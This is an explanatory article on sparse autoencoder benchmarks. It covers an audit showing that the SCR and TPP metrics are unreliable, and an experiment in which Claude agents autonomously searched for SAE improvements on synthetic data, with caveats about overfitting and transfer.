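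At its standard setting, where it otherwise looks acceptable, SCR scored 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect dictionary. Chanin built this dictionary with latents that had exactly the right directions and activations for the 4,096 most frequent features. The result may be because SCR always zeroes a fixed number of latents. A perfect dictionary keeps an unwanted feature in a single latent, so zeroing ten latents also removes nine other features, some of which the classifier may need. That would also help explain why SCR favours worse SAEs when it zeroes 500 latents.

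Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP, and recommends sae-probes as the most reliable of the tests. That test uses far more datasets than the original version of probing and chooses its classifiers' settings by cross-validation. SCR and TPP are two of the five evaluations on which Matryoshka SAEs led, so those two results are poor evidence for them. The audit didn't cover absorption, where Matryoshka SAEs also had a large lead, because that test diagnoses one particular fault rather than measuring overall quality.

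### How far the audit can be trusted

The case against SCR and TPP holds even if the artificial data don't closely resemble a language model's activations. If a test scores flawed dictionaries above a perfect one when the assumptions behind SAEs are true, it needs some other justification before anyone relies on it. The good result for probing is less secure, because real features may be curved or have other structure that the artificial data lack. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated.

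Chanin leniently counts a benchmark as valid if it tracks either MCC or F1. In most of the designs, F1 fell as L0 rose, while MCC held steady or rose slightly. A score that increased with L0 could therefore correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1, as probing for one feature with 16 latents does. Probing for combinations of features correlates positively with both, so L0 is less likely to explain those correlations.

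Some of the evidence against SCR is also weak. In altered versions of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, a range Chanin considers too wide to be noise. But each version had only five trained SAEs, and a ranking of five can change a lot by chance. The perfect dictionary's low rank and the negative correlations at high settings are stronger evidence.

Auto-interpretability and RAVEL can't be tested on artificial activations, because auto-interpretability needs text that a judge can read and RAVEL needs a language model whose answers it can change. For these two, the audit can show whether scores are repeatable and whether they separate SAEs, but not whether a higher score means a better dictionary. The training experiments also used only Gemma-2-2B, and the four very different SAEs had one training seed each.

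### Optimising SAEs against known features

If the true features are known, designers can improve SAEs by scoring them against those features instead of using proxies. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin describes giving this task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model repeatedly proposed a change, trained an SAE on *SynthSAEBench* and wrote up the result, with occasional suggestions from Chanin. Training one SAE took about 20 minutes.

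F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day, about the same as the ordinary classifiers. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. The practical limit on MCC for an SAE with 4,096 latents may be about 0.87, the score Chanin got by training a decoder on the true feature activations.

One of the changes came from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. The SAE encodes an activation, computes the reconstruction error, and passes that error through the encoder. It adds 0.3 times the result to its first estimate and then selects which latents fire. One such correction worked best. With more than three, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well, much as Matching Pursuit SAEs did.

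Bussmann gave Claude agents the same task and reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different method. After encoding, the method switches off any active latent whose removal would not make the reconstruction worse, which is about a third of them. Bussmann had not tested the method on *SAEBench*.

There is no good evidence yet that any of these gains carry over to language models. Chanin found that the correction step seemed to break SAEs trained on real activations. With a smaller correction, any effect was too small to distinguish from noise in *SAEBench*, and the scores often disagreed, with TPP rising while SCR fell. Testing a single change properly takes several seeds and several L0 levels, which Chanin says can easily cost more than $1,000 in compute.

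The gains may also be specific to the artificial data, because the search could have favoured changes that suit this particular set of frequencies and hierarchies. The SAEs are unlikely to have memorised examples, since new activations are easy to generate. A commenter on Chanin's post warned that automated searches try so many ideas that some will appear to work by luck. Chanin agreed that this had probably happened to some extent and planned to repeat the search on artificial models with different properties.
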